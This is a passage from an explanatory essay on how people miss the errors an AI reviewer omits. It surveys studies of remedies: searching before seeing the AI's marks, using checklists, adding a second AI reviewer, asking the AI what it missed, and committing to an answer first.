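People can report an omission error only if they know they made it. If nobody sues over the designer's work, the indemnity clause the chatbot missed will never cost her anything, and she would tell a survey that the chatbot had found all the problems. Surveys therefore include only the errors people have discovered, which may be a small fraction of the total.

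A developer could fail to notice even a large increase in the problems she misses. Suppose she overlooks two important problems a month without AI and three with it, and later learns of one in ten. On average, she would discover a miss every five months without AI and every three or four months with it. Her misses would have risen by half, but she would have trouble telling that from bad luck, especially if her workload had also changed.

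People also misjudge how well they have searched. The car buyers whom the AI tool misled rated it as reliable as the search engine. The radiologists in the eye-tracking experiments had looked for several seconds at many of the abnormalities they missed, so they could truthfully have told a researcher that they had examined those parts of the film.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They asked workers about visible signs of critical thinking, such as checking a fact, because people find it hard to observe the thinking itself. They first showed workers examples to help them recognise these signs, but the examples may also have affected what workers reported. Some people will claim to have checked more carefully than they did, while others who have read that AI makes people lazy may underrate their own effort.

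People report specific recent actions more accurately than they judge their own thoroughness. A developer can probably say whether she opened every file in the last change she reviewed, but not how many bugs she missed in it. Code review software often records which files a reviewer opened, and engineers can often trace a later bug to the change that introduced it. A company could combine these records to count how often reviewers missed a bug that the AI's comments had also missed, and compare that with reviews done without AI. The count would leave out bugs that nobody had found yet.

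## Trials of ways to keep people looking

Developers in the workplace survey offered no strategy against relying too heavily on AI reviews. Researchers have proposed several strategies and tested some. Most aim to raise *q*, the share of the AI's omissions that the user finds, but asking a second AI works by making the list longer.

### Searching before seeing the AI's findings

In the second-reader order, a person finishes their own search before seeing what the AI found. The designer would read her contract, write down her six problems and only then open the chatbot's list of four. If she reads as carefully as she would have without the chatbot, she will finish with at least six. If the chatbot's findings are independent of hers, its list will probably include one or two problems she missed, bringing her total to seven or eight. But she gives up the time the chatbot could have saved her,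 and she may read less carefully because she knows its list is coming.

Radiologists have compared the two orders mostly with software that marks possible nodules on chest CT scans. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, the European Society of Thoracic Imaging calls the software a concurrent reader if its marks are visible while the radiologist reads the scan, and a second reader if they appear only afterwards. The society describes the comparisons as limited and their results as varied. In several of them, radiologists were faster with concurrent marks and only slightly less accurate.

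Two studies disagree on whether it helps radiologists to read scans unaided before seeing the software's marks. *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that a team in Verona found radiologists detected more nodules with the software as second reader than with concurrent marks or no software, but took significantly longer. AuntMinnie's *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read* (2010) reports that a team in Kobe found no significant benefit from reading unaided first.

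Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of human and AI judgments on a wider range of findings. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts on all the findings from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

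| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Missed a finding that was present | 16% | 17% |
| Missed a finding that the AI had also missed (less ambiguous findings only) | 27% | 25% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The third row is close to a direct measurement of *q*. Radiologists found almost the same share of the AI's omissions whether they saw its verdicts from the start (73%) or answered first (75%). The estimate is imprecise because the AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings in the images, and the row covers only some of those misses. The screen listed all 33 findings by name, including the ones the AI had not flagged, so it was more like a checklist than a chatbot's list of problems. This may be why *q* was high in both groups.

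The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, 47 of them to add a finding the AI had flagged. Going by the reported percentages, they added roughly a tenth of the flagged findings they had at first left out. About half of the AI's flags were wrong, so they were right to leave out many of these findings. But using the AI as a second reader helps only people willing to add to their own list. The designer could finish her reading, see "indemnity" on the chatbot's list and dismiss it as a false alarm.

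Fogliato and colleagues were surprised that answering first did not lengthen the task. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest over six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference.

Starting from someone else's findings can still work better than searching alone. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* compares two ways of reading 369 CT scans from a British lung cancer screening trial. Radiologists either read a scan independently or first reviewed the nodules a radiographer had marked and then looked for more. When they started from the marks, they found 90.8% of the nodules instead of 77.5% and took 7.2 minutes per scan instead of 9.1, but they also marked nearly twice as many spots that were not nodules. If the radiographers' lists already contained more than 77.5% of the nodules, the radiologists could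 have improved without finding any of their own. No group searched first and then saw the marks.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* also found that help from the start improved overall accuracy, this time from an AI. But when the AI missed a finding, readers missed it too in 70% of cases. They might have missed many of those findings without the AI, so the 70% does not measure how many misses the AI caused.

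People don't always defer to an AI that answers first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI's reading of a mammogram with second readers who followed a person's. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. These readers were correcting a verdict, which is easier to question than an omission from a list.

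Tufano and colleagues advise using an AI's code review only after a manual one. They think this could uncover more problems without saving time, but they did not test it. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, also recommends an independent first reading. The Swedish breast screening trial used this order, but Conti and colleagues explain that the AI also sorted the mammograms so that only those with the highest risk score got two readers, so any benefit of the order is hard to isolate.

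### Checklists

A checklist can prompt people to look for problems that an AI's list leaves out. With a list of standard clauses, the designer would look for an indemnity clause even if the chatbot hadn't mentioned one.

Berbaum's group became interested in checklists after an experiment in which radiologists described their search aloud and an added nodule did not make them worse at detecting other abnormalities. The group suspected that each radiologist had made up an informal checklist to guide the description. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) tested a formal checklist against satisfaction of search (SOS) errors. Twenty observers followed it while reading 57 chest films, with and without an added nodule.

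The nodule again did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy with the checklist was poor throughout. The average ROC area was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the radiologists who had described their search aloud. The researchers later suggested that the checklist, a printed booklet, had drawn readers' eyes away from the image and imposed a search order that some of them did not normally use.

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) tested a spoken checklist in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, so that readers could keep looking at the film. A nodule on the film still made readers substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). All the radiologists used the checklist, so its effect has to be judged against the group's 2015 study, which had the same design but no checklist.

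In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, radiologists did use the prompts. Without the nodule, they correctly reported an average of 21 abnormalities, 10 of them in response to a checklist item. With the nodule, they correctly reported 17, including 9 in response to an item. False reports also fell with the nodule, from 17 to 13, as one would expect if it had made radiologists require stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality. A checklist can prompt a radiologist to look again at the bones or the heart, but it doesn't change how suspicious a spot must look before she reports it.

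Checklists have worked better for people with less of a routine. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben had 40 medical students read 18 chest films, half of them with a checklist. On films with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found more of them, 50.1% on average. The designer, who seldom reads contracts, is more like these students than like an experienced radiologist.

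A checklist may also work better when people are checking a machine's output for particular faults. *Development and validation of a checklist* describes a test on software-generated radiotherapy plans. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. They always used the checklist second, so practice could explain some of the gain. Eight trainees without the checklist found 53% of the errors and six with it found 70%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

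*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a checklist for people reading X-rays with an AI's help. Fourteen radiographers diagnosed five bone examinations with the AI, then diagnosed the same five again with the checklist as well. Accuracy did not change significantly, and three radiographers did worse the second time. But the researchers included only examinations that the AI had diagnosed correctly, so the radiographers had no AI omissions to catch, and any doubt the checklist raised could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

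A checklist takes time to work through, and it can mislead in the same way as the AI's list. A checklist of standard clauses that leaves out indemnities is incomplete in the same way as a shortened fault tree. The designer would probably allow too little for what was missing, and having worked through every item could make her more willing to sign. The risk is greatest if the same chatbot writes the checklist, since it may overlook the same clause again.

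### Asking a second AI

A second AI can add to the first one's list without asking the user to search. How much it helps depends on how many of the missing items it finds. Suppose the designer's two chatbots each list four of the ten problems. If both miss the same six, she still has four. If their omissions are unrelated, the second should find about 40% of the six that the first missed, giving her between six and seven in total.

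In *Pulmonary nodules on multi-detector row CT scans*, a single radiologist found 50% of the nodules on average. Adding a second radiologist caught about a quarter of the nodules the first had missed, raising the total to 63%. Adding detection software instead caught about half of them, raising the total to 76%. The radiologists agreed with one another more than they agreed with the software, so a second radiologist was more likely to miss the same nodules as the first.

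A tool can miss different things than a human reader does and still catch too few of the reader's misses to help much. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* (2012), a Dutch team found that software raised radiologists' detection of nodules on chest films from 64% to 67.8%, while a second radiologist raised it to 73.1%. The software found only about a tenth of what the first reader had missed.

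Language models often miss the same things. The AI reviewers of scientific papers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

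Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. The errors included factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functionality. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, together found 56.7%. Two Claude reviews also overlapped more. Both found 52.2% of the errors that either one found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

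However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The totals also combine all the kinds of error, so they don't show whether a second model helps with missing functionality. Song discarded one set of Claude reviews after finding most of its text inside the script that had created the files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

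Review by a second model can also make answers worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed and rewrote them without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own, the share rose to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three programs and broke 13 that had worked.

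Claude alone did slightly better than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost. Someone with access to both models would have done better to use the stronger one from the start. A review added roughly 12 to 25 cents and 30 to 75 seconds per problem, which is very little compared with the time a person needs to read a contract.

Neither experiment included people, so they measure how much a second AI adds to *r* but not how the longer list affects *q*. If two chatbots give the designer the same four problems, she may feel especially sure that there are only four, but the lists would also match if both chatbots had overlooked the indemnity.

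### Asking what is missing and disclosing what went unread

Asking the chatbot what it left out is the easiest remedy, but a repeat search by the same model may not find much more. The models that checked clinical notes had nothing definite to look for when asked "is anything missing?" Song reports from an earlier experiment that a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. That work has not been peer reviewed. Starting a new session barely helped in the later data. On a measure that combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its reports are correct, Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one.

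If the chatbot replies that nothing is missing, that could do more harm than the original gap, because the designer would then have an explicit reason to stop checking. She would do better to ask it to list every clause in the contract and what each requires of her, so that she can compare the list with the document.

Another proposal is for the AI to disclose what it did not examine. A chatbot that could open only the first eight pages of a 14-page contract could say so, and the designer would know to read the other six. Software can reliably record which pages it opened, but it can't list a problem it failed to recognise. If the chatbot read the indemnity clause and missed the problem in it, "I read all 14 pages" would be true and would encourage her to sign. A progress bar or completeness score would carry the same risk, because it would measure how much the AI had processed, not how many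 problems it had found.

The evidence for disclosure is indirect. A general warning did little for people given shortened fault trees, but marks on doubtful figures prompted car buyers to search again. A notice that names the unread pages is more like those marks, because it tells the reader where to look. It takes almost no time to read, but if every answer carries one, people may learn to ignore it.

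### Making people commit to an answer first

Software can enforce the second-reader order by hiding the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. Earlier experiments, summarised by Fogliato and colleagues, had mixed results. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to decide first relied less on wrong AI advice. Green and Chen found only marginal gains in accuracy, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato's group found no difference. Deciding first can also take users longer. These experiments mostly used members of the public and tested whether people accepted wrong advice, not whether they found what the advice left out.

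Committing to an answer first might also teach people to check more carefully when they no longer have the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims from evidence cards without an AI.

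People who had seen the evidence first did no better on the new claims than people who had seen the answer first, and may have done worse. Their odds of a correct judgement were about 21% lower (p = 0.052). The two groups also differed in whether they committed to an initial judgement, revised it and got feedback, so the result can't be attributed to the order alone. The AI's answers during practice were always correct, so people got no experience of catching its mistakes.

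A less demanding approach is to have people build an analysis step by step with the AI instead of reading a finished one. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) compared the two as part of a larger experiment. The step-by-step group was 3.19 points ahead, with a margin of error from slightly behind to 6.5 points ahead. The analysis covers only people with complete data, 153 in the step-by-step group and 206 in the other, so differences in who dropped out could have affected the result. The step-by-step group reported slightly less effort in preparing (6.17 against 6.55), which suggests that doing more of the work need not feel harder.
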